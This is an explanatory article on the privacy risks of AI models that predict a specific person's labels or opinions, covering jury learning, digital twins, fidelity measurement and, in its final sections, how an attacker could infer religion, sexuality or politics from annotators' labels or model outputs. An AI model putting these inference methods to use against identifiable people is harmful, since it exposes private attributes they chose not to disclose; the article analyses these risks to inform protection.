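# Privacy Risks of AI Models That Predict a Particular Person's Opinions

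## Models that predict one person's labels

An individualized prediction model is an AI model that predicts the labels, answers or choices of one specific person, rather than those of a group or an average person. That person might be a crowd worker who once rated online comments for toxicity, a survey participant, or a doctor who grades eye scans. Given a comment or question the person has never seen, the model predicts how they would judge it. Researchers mostly build such models to keep minority opinions from being lost in an average. But the model then contains information about the modelled person, the real individual whose judgments it predicts. Someone might use it to infer that person's religion or politics, or keep using it after the person has asked for deletion. How serious these risks are depends a good deal on how the model works and where it stores the information about the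 person.

### From a single truth to individual annotators

To train a system that detects toxic comments, a developer needs comments that people have already judged. Annotators, often paid crowd workers, read each comment and give it a label, which is one person's judgment of one item. Several annotators usually label the same comment. When they disagree, the developer ordinarily treats the majority's label (or the average rating) as the truth and trains the system on that.

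Taking a majority vote is sensible when there is a right answer and the stray labels come from inattention. It is less suited to toxicity, which people judge differently. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, calculated that annotators in one large collection of social media comments disagreed with each other 35.9% of the time about whether a comment was toxic at all. Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, point out that a majority vote can leave a system learning from contradictory labels, because one set of annotators may find a phrase offensive while a different set, looking at another sentence with the same phrase, does not. The vote also tends to overrule the same people each time. Annotators who belong to the group that a comment attacks often differ from the majority, and Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023), in *When the Majority is Wrong*,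 argue that they are best placed to judge whether it does harm.

Researchers have modelled individual annotators since at least 1979, when the statisticians Dawid and Skene estimated each annotator's error rates to recover a single hidden correct answer. In *Who Said What*, Guan, Gulshan and colleagues (2017) modelled individual doctors who grade diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, and then learned how much weight to give each doctor, but the goal was still one better diagnosis. According to *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), researchers later came to treat the disagreement itself as the thing to predict. The same survey cites a study of four language tasks in which annotators contradicted their own earlier responses around a quarter of the time, so some of what a model learns about an annotator is presumably noise.

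### Jury learning

Gordon and colleagues let whoever runs a classifier choose whose judgment it should reproduce when people disagree. That person picks a jury, and the system predicts how the jurors would vote.

The study used a public dataset of 107,620 comments, each rated by five annotators from a pool of 17,280. Every annotator rated at least 20 comments, and few rated more, on a scale from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic). Annotators also gave their gender, race, education, political affiliation and age, and said whether they were parents and whether religion was important in their lives. The dataset therefore contains few judgments from each person, but links them to sensitive personal information.

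To predict a rating, the system first uses a language model, already trained on a large number of tweets, to turn the comment into a list of numbers. Comments with similar content get similar lists. The system then looks up the annotator embedding, a list of 32 numbers that represents how one annotator tends to label. These numbers start out random, and training adjusts them until they help predict that annotator's ratings. Other lists represent the groups the annotator belongs to, such as women or conservatives. Because each person supplies only about 20 ratings, the model also has to rely on ratings from similar people. The group lists make this possible, while the annotator's own list captures how he or she differs from the group. A type of network designed for recommender systems combines all the lists and outputs a prediction of the rating this annotator would give the comment.

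A moderator then fills the twelve seats of a jury, either by describing the jurors (for example, six women and six men) or by choosing particular annotators. The system randomly draws annotators who fit the description, predicts each one's rating and averages the twelve. It repeats this with fresh draws (100 in the evaluation) and takes the median of the averages as the verdict, so one odd draw or one badly modelled juror seldom decides the result. The moderator can also inspect a single juror and see the predicted rating next to the person's background details and every label they gave.

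Gordon and colleagues measured accuracy by the average gap between predicted and actual ratings. A standard classifier, which makes one prediction per comment for everybody, was off by 0.90 points on comments it had not been trained on. A version of their model with group information but no annotator identities was off by 0.81, and the full model by 0.61. This is perhaps the paper's most important result for privacy, because most of the improvement came from knowing which individual was rating rather than which groups the person belonged to.

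The researchers then recruited 18 moderators from Discord and Reddit to compose juries for a hypothetical platform, and excluded two who had used the category "Other" to mean "anyone". The remaining 16 chose far more diverse juries than the dataset would supply, with 2.9 times the share of non-white jurors. On these jurors' labels the standard classifier's error rose to 1.05, against 0.62 for jury learning, which suggests that the moderators had picked the sort of people whose labels an average predicts worst. The juries reversed the standard classifier's decision on 13.6% of comments, mostly the more divisive ones. The study shows that the choice of jurors makes a practical difference, and hence that someone might want to use the system, but with 16 people and a hypothetical platform it cannot show that a real community would prefer the outcome.

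The privacy question in its present form dates from the jury learning paper. A year earlier, Davani and colleagues had remarked that modelling annotators' personal biases could endanger their anonymity, especially in small pools. Jury learning made this risk concrete by letting a stranger predict how thousands of real people, whose politics and religiosity were on record, would judge material they had never seen. Gordon and colleagues acknowledged that an attacker might recover such details, and suggested warning annotators and using differential privacy, which mathematically limits how much one person's data can change a system's output.

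### Where the information about the person sits

In jury learning, the annotator has a row in a table. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *You Are What You Annotate*, use the same device in its plainest form, a learned matrix with one row per annotator, and their additions enlarge the model by less than 1%. Xu and Jurgens write the general scheme as

*p*(*y* | *h*, *e*)

where *y* is the label, *h* the list of numbers for the item and *e* the list for the annotator. Swap in another *e* and the same network predicts somebody else. It is tempting to conclude that deleting the row deletes the person. However, the shared network also learned from that person's labels during training, so the row is the most concentrated trace of the annotator without being the only one.

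Davani and colleagues give each annotator a separate output instead. Shared layers convert the text into 768 numbers, and each annotator's own final layer turns those numbers into a predicted label. They tested this on 27,665 posts from the social network Gab, which 18 annotators had checked for hate speech. Information about each annotator is stored in a small block of weights (the adjustable numbers inside a network) that nobody else uses and, to a lesser extent, in the shared layers. They also tested a completely separate model for each annotator, which keeps people's data apart because each model contains only one person's labels. But this approach took 158 minutes to train instead of 22, and it predicted individual labels less well because no model could learn from the other annotators.

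Giving each annotator a separate output takes a lot of computation when there are thousands of annotators, and the task may not require that much individual detail. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) reports that grouping annotators who tend to agree and modelling each group works better than using the majority vote or one model per annotator. A developer who only wants a better classifier might therefore get it without modelling any particular person.

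In large language models, information about a person can be harder to locate. Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, fine-tuned (further trained) a language model on 147,297 labels from 2,614 annotators. Each training example began with an annotator's number, such as 72, followed by the text, and the model had to predict the rating that annotator 72 gave. Whatever connects "72" with a tendency to find emails rude is spread through weights used for all annotators, rather than stored in a separate row or layer for that person, and including the number lets the model use it. Adding the number improved predictions far more than adding age, gender, race and education did. For annotators who were absent from the training data, neither helped.

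A digital twin is a language model that receives data about one real person and an instruction to answer as that person. It can work without changing the model's weights. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. To simulate a participant, they put the interview transcript, which averaged some 6,500 words, into the model's prompt. When they added survey answers, the twins matched 72.8% of the participants' own responses to a standard social survey. The personal data in this method is stored as text, which anyone with access can read, copy or delete. The prompt in *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration* (2026) opens with "You are the Digital Twin of a specific human", followed by the participant's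 profile and, in the fuller version, logs of the original answers.

The data needed to predict a person's labels can fit in a prompt. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) compares prompts that contain examples of an annotator's past labels with prompts that contain a written profile of the annotator's tendencies. A summary seems more private than a full record, but it may make the predictions less accurate. In *Synthetic Personalities*, Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) built digital twins of 500 members of a long-running German household panel. When they used all the available information, raw answers produced more accurate twins than a narrative summary did with every model they tried. They needed no special interviews, because the panel already held more than 900 answers per respondent from 2023 alone. They note that companies accumulate comparable records through loyalty programmes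 and repeat surveys.

*From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) separates methods that adjust a model's weights from methods that leave the weights fixed and improve the prompt. Many systems do both, so the word "fine-tuned" does not establish whether a particular person's data is in the weights or the prompt. Park and colleagues also fine-tuned a model on the interviews and answers of other participants, and supplied the modelled person's own data in the prompt. The weights then carry traces of those other participants, while the modelled person's data remains separate text. One entry in a 2025 research competition fine-tuned a language model on examples from all the annotators, then filled the prompt with as many of one annotator's past labels as possible, so it used the same people's data in both places. The competition, which Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025)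 describe in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, shows how routine this kind of prediction has become. One of its two tasks was to predict the label that a particular annotator, identified by a code, would choose, and the organisers released the annotators' ages and genders along with the data.

### Mimetic models and their neighbours

Labels capture only a small part of a person's behaviour. *Mimetic Models* (McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2022) named a more ambitious kind of model, the mimetic model, which is an algorithm that learns from a specific person's data in some domain and aims to predict and simulate what that person would do in new situations there. Chess engines that play like a particular player already fit the description. A mimetic model has to generate new behaviour and respond to situations as they arise, so a set of ready-made outputs does not qualify.

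McIlroy-Young and colleagues distinguish four roles. The *target* is the person whose behaviour the model simulates, the *creator* builds the model, the *operator* uses it, and the *interactor* plays against it, talks to it or perhaps just watches it. One person can hold several roles, as when someone trains a model on their own emails and lets it reply. In jury learning, by contrast, the annotator is the target, the research team is the creator, the moderator is the operator, and the user whose comment the jury judges is, loosely, the interactor. These roles are useful for thinking about consent, since a target may have dealt with the creator but never heard of the operator. Much of the paper concerns harms that can follow even when everyone knows that the model is a model. The definition does not fit every individualized prediction model neatly. For instance, a prompted twin has not strictly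 been trained on its target, though the four roles still apply to it.

A *demographic persona* is a language model instructed to answer as a type of person, such as a Hispanic woman in her forties with a college degree. Kinzinger and Hartmann note that a researcher can combine individual twins into any group, but cannot break a persona down into individuals. But a persona can in effect model an individual if its description fits only one person. Orlikowski and colleagues found that demographic details improved predictions mainly for annotators whose combination of details was unique, which suggests that the model was using the combination as a substitute for an ID number. Partly out of concern for privacy, Fleisig and colleagues predicted ratings from demographics and survey answers without linking a person's ratings through an ID. Yet more than 91% of the distinct sets of answers in their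 data belonged to only one annotator.

*Recommender systems* also model individual people, and jury learning borrowed its network from them. A film service predicts what a customer will like so that it can offer it to that customer, who can decline, whereas an individualized prediction model supplies a prediction of the person's judgment to someone else. McIlroy-Young and colleagues mention autoplay as a case where the two uses overlap, since a service that picks and starts the next film has chosen for the viewer.

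*Deepfakes* imitate a person's face or voice, typically in a recording prepared in advance. They need not contain any information about what the person thinks, and a convincing one can make a politician appear to say things that no model of the politician's opinions would predict. A deepfake that can hold a conversation, with a model of the target composing the replies, is also a mimetic model.

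## How closely a model can match a particular person

Fidelity is how closely a model's predictions match what the modelled person says or does. To measure it, researchers withhold some of the person's answers from the model, have it predict them, and compare its predictions with the real answers. The percentage of correct predictions means little on its own. If nine in ten people answer yes to a question, a model that predicts yes for everyone is right 90% of the time without using any information about the individual.

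### What to compare a score with

Guessing the most common answer is the lowest baseline. A model given only demographics, such as the person's age, sex, race and politics, sets a slightly higher one. Anything a richer model gains over it must come from more personal information. The third comparison is test-retest agreement, which is how often people repeat their own answers when asked again, typically two weeks later. This figure falls well short of 100% because people waver, misread questions or never had a settled view.

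A model can in principle predict a person's answers more accurately than the person repeats them, although researchers often call this test-retest agreement a ceiling. Suppose someone's answers to a question vary at random, and they say yes four times in five. Two of their answers will agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), while a model that always predicts yes will be right 80% of the time. Retest agreement is better understood as a benchmark for how consistent a person's answers are.

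Studies also differ in what they count as accurate. Some require the prediction to match the person's answer exactly. Others give partial credit for closeness, so that predicting 6 when the person chose 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 scores 0.833. Random answers can score above 0.6 on this measure. A third measure, correlation across people, shows whether the model orders people correctly on a question, even if it gets everyone's exact answer wrong.

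### Two large tests

Park and colleagues' study of 1,052 American adults, which they revised in November 2026, includes all three comparisons. The main test used 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes and circumstances, and a prediction counted as correct only if it exactly matched the person's answer. Guessing the sample's most common answer was right 59.3% of the time, and using demographics raised this to just 60.4%. A twin given the person's two-hour interview reached 69.4%, and one given both the interview and the person's other survey answers reached 72.8%. When participants answered the same questions again two weeks later, they matched their own earlier answers 79.5% of the time.

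The model given only demographics scores 19.1 points below the retest figure, and adding interview and survey answers closes 12.4 points of that gap, or about 65%. Some researchers instead divide a model's accuracy by the retest figure. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) cites a set of twins with 71.7% accuracy, "about 87.7%" of the human benchmark. Park and colleagues' best prompted twins would score 92% on this measure, which sounds close to a copy of the person, but the demographics-only model would score 76% without any information specific to the individual. The share of the gap closed is a fairer summary because it leaves out the accuracy that demographics alone provide.

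A smaller language model that Park and colleagues fine-tuned on other participants' answers to the same questions did better still, at 75.2%. When it was fine-tuned with demographics alone, it reached only 62.2%, so its accuracy depended heavily on the personal material. Decision trees, a much older kind of statistical model, reached 72.6% using other participants' answers but no interviews. An organisation that already holds many people's answers to a question may not need a frontier model to predict another person's answer.

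Some of this accuracy comes from retrieving answers that were already in the interview. Park and colleagues removed 27 survey questions that nearly duplicated interview questions, then had a language model search 200 participants' transcripts for answers to the rest. The interview stated the answer to 10.5% of a person's questions, and either stated or implied it for 41.4%. For example, one participant mentioned having been on disability for about 17 years, which answers whether they have a supervisor at work. Opinions were covered much less. Transcripts stated or implied 26% of answers on politics and voting and 24% on social and moral attitudes, and stated outright only 2% and 1%. Even where a transcript gave neither an answer nor a clear basis for one, the interview twins were 5 points more accurate than predictions based on demographics. So on many of the questions people would consider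 most private, the twin extrapolates, with modest success, from what the person said about other topics.

Interview and survey answers did not improve predictions in economic games, in which participants divided or invested real money. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.29 with these answers and 0.27 with demographics. Predicting the average choice for every participant gave an error of 0.28, and people's own choices two weeks apart differed by 0.21. The twins' choices were too close to the one that earns the most money. Few transcripts contained clues about how the person would play, and what people say about their values may be a poor guide to how they behave when generosity costs them money.

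Three of the paper's authors have since founded Simile, a company that develops simulations of people, and the interviews are not public. The study's design and first analyses predate the company, but a large test by a different group is still useful, and its results are far less favorable.

For *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025; published in *Science Advances* in 2026), Peng, Gui and colleagues invited back people who had already answered over 500 questions for the public dataset Twin-2K-500. The participants and their digital twins then took part in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as whether they would share an article or apply for a job. On the measure that rewards closeness, twins with the full profile scored 0.748 and twins with 14 demographic facts scored 0.746, a difference that could easily be chance. The model with no information about the person scored 0.734, and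 random answers scored 0.629.

The full profile did help to tell people apart. The average correlation across people was 0.197, against 0.145 for demographics alone, which is still weak but a real improvement. Peng and colleagues explain how correlation can rise when accuracy doesn't. If two people with similar demographics rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4 out of 7, a demographics-only model might predict 3 for both, while the full twins might predict 3 and 5. Each prediction is still off by one, but the twins' predictions show which person feels less in control. This matters for privacy because an advertiser looking for the most receptive tenth of its customers needs to rank them but doesn't need their exact answers.

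Peng and colleagues also found that the twins' answers were closer to the bare model's than to those of the people they represented. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) cites a separate analysis, which found that the Twin-2K-500 twins were easier to predict from a few profile variables than the real people were. Accuracy was 0.765 with demographics alone and 0.757 after adding 500 of a person's own answers. Park and colleagues ran a similar check and got the opposite result for their most detailed twins, which agreed with the person 73% of the time and with a generic simulation 64% of the time.

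### Why the results differ

A model's accuracy probably depends on how closely the questions a person has already answered relate to the ones it has to predict. Li, Mo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *HugAgent*. They interviewed 54 people about healthcare, surveillance cameras and zoning, then had models predict each person's other views, such as whether more reliable technology would make them more supportive of cameras. GPT-4o was right 58.5% of the time when given only demographics, and 74.7% of the time when given the person's interview answers on the same topic. When it was given the person's answers on a different topic, its accuracy was 58.6%, about the same as with demographics alone.

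Predictions based on same-topic interview answers were 16 percentage points more accurate than predictions based on demographics. They were only 9 points more accurate than always guessing the most common answer, which ignores the individual and was right 65.8% of the time.

*When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (Jia, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) tested models on a similarly distant task in the Netherlands. It used people's past answers to one-off surveys on particular topics to predict their later answers to a panel's regular questions on matters like health, work and politics. The best model was right 51.5% of the time when given background facts and 53.6% when given the most useful of the person's earlier answers.

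| Study | What counts as accurate | Demographics or background only | With the person's own answers | Retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues, General Social Survey | Same answer | 60.4% | 72.8% | 79.5% |
| Li and colleagues, current views, GPT-4o | Same answer | 58.5% | 74.7% | 84.8% |
| Jia and colleagues, regular panel questions | Same answer | 51.5% | 53.6% | – |
| Peng and colleagues, new studies | Closeness on the scale | 74.6% | 74.8% | – |

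Park and colleagues' twins had an advantage because the model, when predicting one survey answer, could see most of the person's other answers to the same survey. Peng and colleagues deliberately chose unfamiliar material. As a check, they trained a conventional statistical model on the full profiles and up to 650 participants' actual answers to the question being predicted, but its correlation stayed below 0.29. This suggests that the language model was not the main obstacle and that the 500 answers in each profile contained little information about how a person would respond to the new studies.

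Kinzinger and Hartmann's twins of German panel members, built from ordinary socio-economic microdata, fall near the other end of the range. On 183 held-out questions, the best configuration reached 78.8% accuracy, and the highest correlation was 0.590, three times the average that Peng and colleagues found. The accuracy figure gives partial credit for close answers, so it isn't comparable to the 72.8% for exact matches, and the correlation is more informative. The panel covers subjects such as work, family, household equipment and the use of time, where one answer often constrains another, and the held-out questions came from the same panel as the known ones. More known answers improved the results, with diminishing returns. Companies with comparable records could probably build useful twins too, at least for questions close to what those records cover.

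Models of annotators also have an advantage because they predict the same kind of judgment they were trained on. Most of jury learning's improvement came from modelling the individual annotator. *Personalized Prediction of Perceived Message Effectiveness* (2026) uses prompted twins for a similar task, predicting how someone will rate a message from that person's ratings of other messages. Accuracy was stable with as few as one to seven earlier ratings. A few ratings may be enough to model someone, or most people may give similar ratings, which would make accuracy high even without information about the individual. The paper reports that measures sensitive to such imbalance varied more.

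The kind of input matters as well as the amount. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) compares twins given demographics with twins given people's memories of the Covid pandemic. On a personality questionnaire, the memories did slightly worse, at 0.753 against 0.764, and the two together scored 0.765. Memories of a pandemic are personal, but they apparently give a model little useful information about conscientiousness. Garzón, Baron and colleagues (2026), in *From Demographics to Survey Anchors*, had more success using about 175 answers from a European survey on ageing to predict attitudes to retirement saving. Models given only demographics drifted towards average answers and showed too much knowledge of finance, rarely making the mistakes or giving the "don't know" answers that real respondents did. Adding the survey answers reduced both problems but did not eliminate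 them.

The amount of data about a person seems to matter less than choosing the relevant parts. When Park and colleagues deleted a random 80% of each interview, accuracy fell by only 2.3 points. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* likewise identifies the main difficulty as working out which earlier answers bear on a new question and how. A person who keeps an interview short to disclose less may therefore gain less protection than they expect.

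The choice of model probably explains less. Peng and colleagues tried several, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and got their best overall results from GPT-4.1 with its randomness turned off, which had an accuracy of 0.752 and a correlation of 0.232. The three models that Jia and colleagues compared scored within three points of each other. However, Park and colleagues used Claude Opus 5.5, a later model than any of these, and a model of that generation might make better predictions from the Twin-2K-500 profiles.

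Changes of mind are harder to predict than settled views. Li and colleagues also described a new situation to each participant, such as a rule that camera footage would be kept for only two days, and asked how it affected their opinion. Predictions counted as correct if they were within two points on a ten-point scale or one point on a five-point scale. The best model reached 68.6%, compared with 85.7% for people's own consistency, though the human figure comes from only 13 people, so the exact gap is uncertain. Several models did no better than always choosing the most common answer, which scored 58.2%. The models' usual mistake was to predict no change. On healthcare, GPT-4o recognised whether a person's view had changed only 49.4% of the time, but when it predicted a change, it mostly got the direction right. The tendency to miss changes is a concern for anyone whose opinions are predicted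 by a model that stays in use for years, because it will keep predicting opinions they have given up.

### Whether the models are too inaccurate to matter

A sceptic could argue from these results that individualized prediction models pose little threat to privacy, because a prediction exposes someone only if it is true and the reader could not have guessed it anyway. In Peng and colleagues' studies, accuracy was only 0.002 higher with 500 personal answers than with 14 demographic facts. An employer who consulted such a model would learn roughly what the employee's age, education and party already suggested, and could not tell which of the remaining predictions were right.

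This is a good argument about those twins on those questions, but it does not carry over to models answering questions closer to their data, where the personal gain was 12 points on the General Social Survey and 16 on the same-topic questions in HugAgent. It also assumes that a model has to predict exact answers, but a modest correlation is enough to rank a large group of people and act on the top of the list. A model might also get someone's politics right even if its imitation of them would not fool a friend. In *TwinVoice* (Du, Guo and colleagues, 2025), models picked which of four replies a particular person or fictional character had given. On a subset that people also attempted, GPT-5 was right 60.0% of the time and a majority vote of the human guessers was right 66.0% of the time. The models were relatively good at keeping opinions and word choice consistent, and worst at tone and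 at recalling what the person had said before.

Errors also do harm. When a twin is wrong, it attributes an opinion to an identified person who does not hold it, and someone may act on it. The errors are also systematic. Peng and colleagues found that twins gave answers more accepting of algorithms in hiring than the people they represented did, were more likely to describe others as fair and trustworthy, and were less likely to call online targeting an intrusion on their privacy. A company that asked its customers' twins about targeted advertising would underestimate how much the customers mind it. Data-protection law includes a duty of accuracy, but a person can invoke it only after finding out that the prediction exists.

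Misattributing an opinion to someone seems to be a different wrong from a loss of privacy, closer to misquoting them. Low fidelity does reduce the amount of true information that leaks, but it replaces that harm with misattribution, and the person affected may have to reveal their actual opinion to correct the false one. Ordinary users are also unlikely to know when to distrust a twin, since even experts seem to misjudge how twins behave. Peng and colleagues asked 68 people, mostly scholars and managers, to forecast the results of five experiments, and the forecasts were less accurate for the twins than for the humans.

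### Who is modelled well, and on which question

Accuracy also varies from person to person. Peng and colleagues found that digital twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes, moderate politics and moderate religious attendance. Pew Research Center, summarising research, notes that AI estimates of public opinion tend to stereotype groups, represent Republican views less well than Democratic ones and understate disagreement. Models are therefore more likely to misstate the opinions of people outside the mainstream.

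Richer data can narrow some of these differences. In Park and colleagues' study, the gap between the best- and worst-predicted ideological groups fell from 7.9 points with demographics to 5.2 with interview and survey answers. The groups differed by the same 5.2 points in how consistently they answered when retested. The gap by education fell from 6.9 points to 2.7, but the gap by religious attendance grew from 2.7 to 3.9. Accuracy barely differed by gender.

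Broad categories like these may miss the people at most risk. Jia and colleagues found no large differences by gender, age or type of household, but their models did worst on people with rare patterns of answers and best on people who answered like everyone else. A model can do well on typical people without capturing anything specific to them. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) likewise notes that a model can achieve low average error on personality by staying near the population average, so low error alone is not evidence of individual prediction. The paper therefore examines people with unusually high or low levels of a trait, and finds convincing results only for a few combinations of model and trait.

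For the same reason, a model's average accuracy does not indicate how exposed one person is on one sensitive question. A twin that is right on 72.8% of 150 questions gets about 109 right and 41 wrong. The 109 might include the person's view on abortion, or only easy matters such as whether they have a supervisor. For an attribute that few people share, even the accuracy on that single question can be misleading. Suppose that 50 people in a group of 1,000 hold a stigmatised belief. A model that predicts "no" for everyone is 95% accurate and exposes nobody. A second model correctly identifies 40 of the 50 but wrongly attributes the belief to 38 of the other 950. Its accuracy is almost the same, at 95.2%, but a person it flags has a 51% chance of holding the belief, compared with 5% for a person picked at random.

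## Inferring private attributes from a person's labels

Attribute inference means working out a fact about a person, such as their religion, from other data about them, even if they never mentioned the subject. For example, an annotator might rate jokes about communion wafers as very toxic but equally crude jokes about football as harmless. This is weak evidence that the annotator is a practising Catholic, since some atheists also dislike such jokes and some Catholics don't mind them. But an annotator supplies many labels, which together can give stronger evidence.

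How much an attacker can learn depends on their access. A *label holder* has the person's real labels, for example from a dataset that researchers share. A *query-only attacker* can ask a model how the person would label a comment, but sees only the predictions. An *embedding holder* has a copy of the annotator embedding, and usually the rest of the model too.

### Why ordinary opinions give people away

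Labels can reveal an attribute only if people who have it label some items differently from people who don't. This is often the case when people label toxicity. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) finds that polarised ratings are linked to annotators' ethnicity in all but one of its datasets and to their gender in two. For religion, the pattern changes steadily from irreligious to very religious annotators, while the effect of age varies by dataset. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier work in which LGBTQ annotators tended to find homophobic content more toxic than other people did.

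Labels can reveal private attributes that they have no obvious connection to. In *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013) used the Facebook Likes of 58,466 American volunteers to predict their sexuality, religion, politics and other traits. Fewer than 5% of the gay users had liked an explicitly gay page, so the predictions relied mostly on popular pages such as "Britney Spears", each only moderately informative. Health can be inferred in the same way. The paper mentions an American retailer that predicted customers' pregnancies from their shopping.

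Kosinski and colleagues scored their model on pairs of people. Given one Democrat and one Republican, it told them apart 85% of the time. It scored 82% for a Christian and a Muslim, 88% for a gay and a straight man, and 75% for a lesbian and a straight woman. Random guessing would score 50%. These figures don't measure how often the model would be right about one person. Christians made up 90% of the sample for religion, so always guessing "Christian" would be right for 90% of individuals but score only 50% on pairs.

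To use such patterns, an attacker ordinarily needs data on some people's attributes and labels together, which research datasets provide. *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026) uses two such datasets, the toxicity dataset used in jury learning and a dataset of hate speech labels. Both record details such as annotators' sexuality, race and politics, and the toxicity dataset also records income.

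People who declined to disclose an attribute have the most to lose from inference, because attributes the dataset already states don't need to be inferred. In a sample of 5,002 annotators from the toxicity collection, Orlikowski and colleagues list 346 under "Prefer not to say" for sexual orientation (a few of them because they had given conflicting answers). An attacker could learn from the other 4,656 how labels vary with sexual orientation, then use that pattern to try to infer the orientation of the 346.

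### Eight toxic labels out of ten

Bayes' rule gives the probability that someone has an attribute, given the evidence. Suppose that 5% of annotators have a private attribute, and that those who have it call a certain kind of comment toxic 60% of the time, while everyone else does so 30% of the time. Someone with access to the labels finds that one annotator called eight out of ten such comments toxic.

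Before looking at the labels, the odds that this annotator has the attribute are 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. Each "toxic" label doubles the odds, because people with the attribute are twice as likely to give it (0.6 / 0.3). Each "not toxic" label multiplies them by 0.57 (0.4 / 0.7). Eight of one and two of the other multiply the odds by

2⁸ × (0.4 / 0.7)² ≈ 83.6

which turns 1 to 19 into about 4.4 to 1, a probability of 81%.

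Most people with the attribute would reveal it far less clearly. On average, they label six of ten comments toxic, which raises the probability that they have the attribute to only 26%. Among 1,000 annotators, 50 have the attribute, and about eight of them would label eight or more comments toxic, as would one or two of the other 950. An attacker who infers the attribute from eight or more toxic labels would usually be right but would miss more than 40 of the 50 people who have it.

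The 81% also depends on a large difference between the groups. If people with the attribute called the comments toxic 40% of the time instead of 60%, the same eight labels would raise the probability to just 28%.

The calculation also assumes that the labels are independent, meaning that once the attacker knows whether a person has the attribute, one label doesn't help predict the next. Real labels are unlikely to be independent in this way. Some people are easily offended by everything, so their eighth "toxic" label adds little information to the first seven. If the ten labels carried only as much information as five independent ones, four of them "toxic", the probability would be 32%. An attacker can reduce this problem by comparing the person's labels on the relevant comments with their labels on unrelated ones, as in the example of the communion wafers and the football jokes.

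### When the attacker has the person's own words or labels

Language models make this sort of inference easier because they already associate opinions and turns of phrase with kinds of people, so an attacker no longer has to assemble a reference group and train a model on it. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) gave nine language models the comments from 520 Reddit profiles and asked for eight attributes, including location, income, age and relationship status. In one example, a user complains about waiting for a "hook turn", and GPT-4 infers that the user lives in Melbourne, where drivers make that manoeuvre. The best model's first guess was right about 85% of the time, and its top three guesses included the right answer about 95% of the time.

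Those figures probably overstate the models' accuracy. Staab and colleagues chose forums where personal details were likely to come up. They had no access to the users' real details, so they read the profiles themselves, looked things up where necessary, and treated their own conclusions as the truth. The test therefore measures how well a model matches a careful human reader, and leaves out anything that a human reader could not have found. They estimate that the model does this at a hundredth of the cost. The test also did not cover religion, politics, sexuality or health.

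A more recent test shows how weak signals add up to reveal a person's politics. In *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o to tell Republicans from Democrats by what they wrote on other subjects. They tested it on 3,511 people from a debating site who had stated their party, and on 1,992 Reddit users whom they classified by whether their well-received comments were in a conservative or a Democratic forum. They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of the model's identifications that are correct with the share of the people in a group that it finds. Random guessing would score 0.5 here, and a perfect score is 1.

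GPT-4o scored 0.606, not much better than guessing, when given a Reddit user's comments from one non-political forum. The score rose to 0.799 when Lee and colleagues pooled its predictions across a user's forums and kept only the highest-confidence ones. The same procedure reached 0.685 on the debating site. Arguments about religion gave a score of 0.742 on that site, close to the 0.750 for openly political ones, whereas sport, music and fashion revealed less. The inference still worked after the researchers filtered out leftover political content.

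The Reddit users were committed partisans, with equal numbers from each side, and people on their own side had upvoted their comments. A random group of people with milder views would be harder to classify. However, GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may well do better.

An annotator's labels contain less information about them than a page of their writing. Most annotators in the toxicity collection rated about 20 comments, of which perhaps one or two concern any particular group, so someone holding the labels would seldom have the ten relevant ones used in the Bayes example. Other collections have far more labels per person. In one dataset of emotion labels in Deng and colleagues' benchmark, 82 annotators labelled an average of 2,361 examples each.

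### Why ten predictions are not ten labels

A query-only attacker might ask a model about the same ten comments, receive eight predictions of "toxic" and put them into the formula. The resulting 81% would usually be too high. Ten real labels record ten separate reactions by the person, whereas the model computes all ten predictions from a single embedding learned from earlier labels, so any error in the embedding affects every prediction.

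A deliberately simple model shows how large the difference can be. Suppose its embedding records only whether an annotator is harsh or lenient, and it predicts "toxic" on eight of the ten comments for harsh annotators and on two for lenient ones. Suppose also that 60% of people with the attribute are harsh, compared with 30% of everyone else. Eight toxic predictions then reveal only that the annotator is harsh. This doubles the odds that the annotator has the attribute, raising the probability from 5% to 9.5%. A thousand more queries would leave it at 9.5%, because the model's predictions depend on nothing else about the annotator.

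Real embeddings hold more than one fact. Jury learning's has 32 numbers, and an attacker can draw out different aspects of it by asking about varied comments. But the amount the attacker can learn is still limited. If each prediction were a weighted sum of the 32 numbers, 32 suitably different predictions would determine all the rest. Jury learning's network is more complicated, but by the data processing inequality, no calculation on an embedding can produce information about the person that wasn't already in the embedding or the calculation's other inputs.

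A model's predictions can still reveal a lot about a person if it was trained on many of their labels. Ten predictions from a model trained on 2,000 of someone's labels could be more informative than ten new labels from that person. But if a model was trained on only 20 of their labels, none about religion, its predictions about religious jokes are largely estimates of how similar people would label them.

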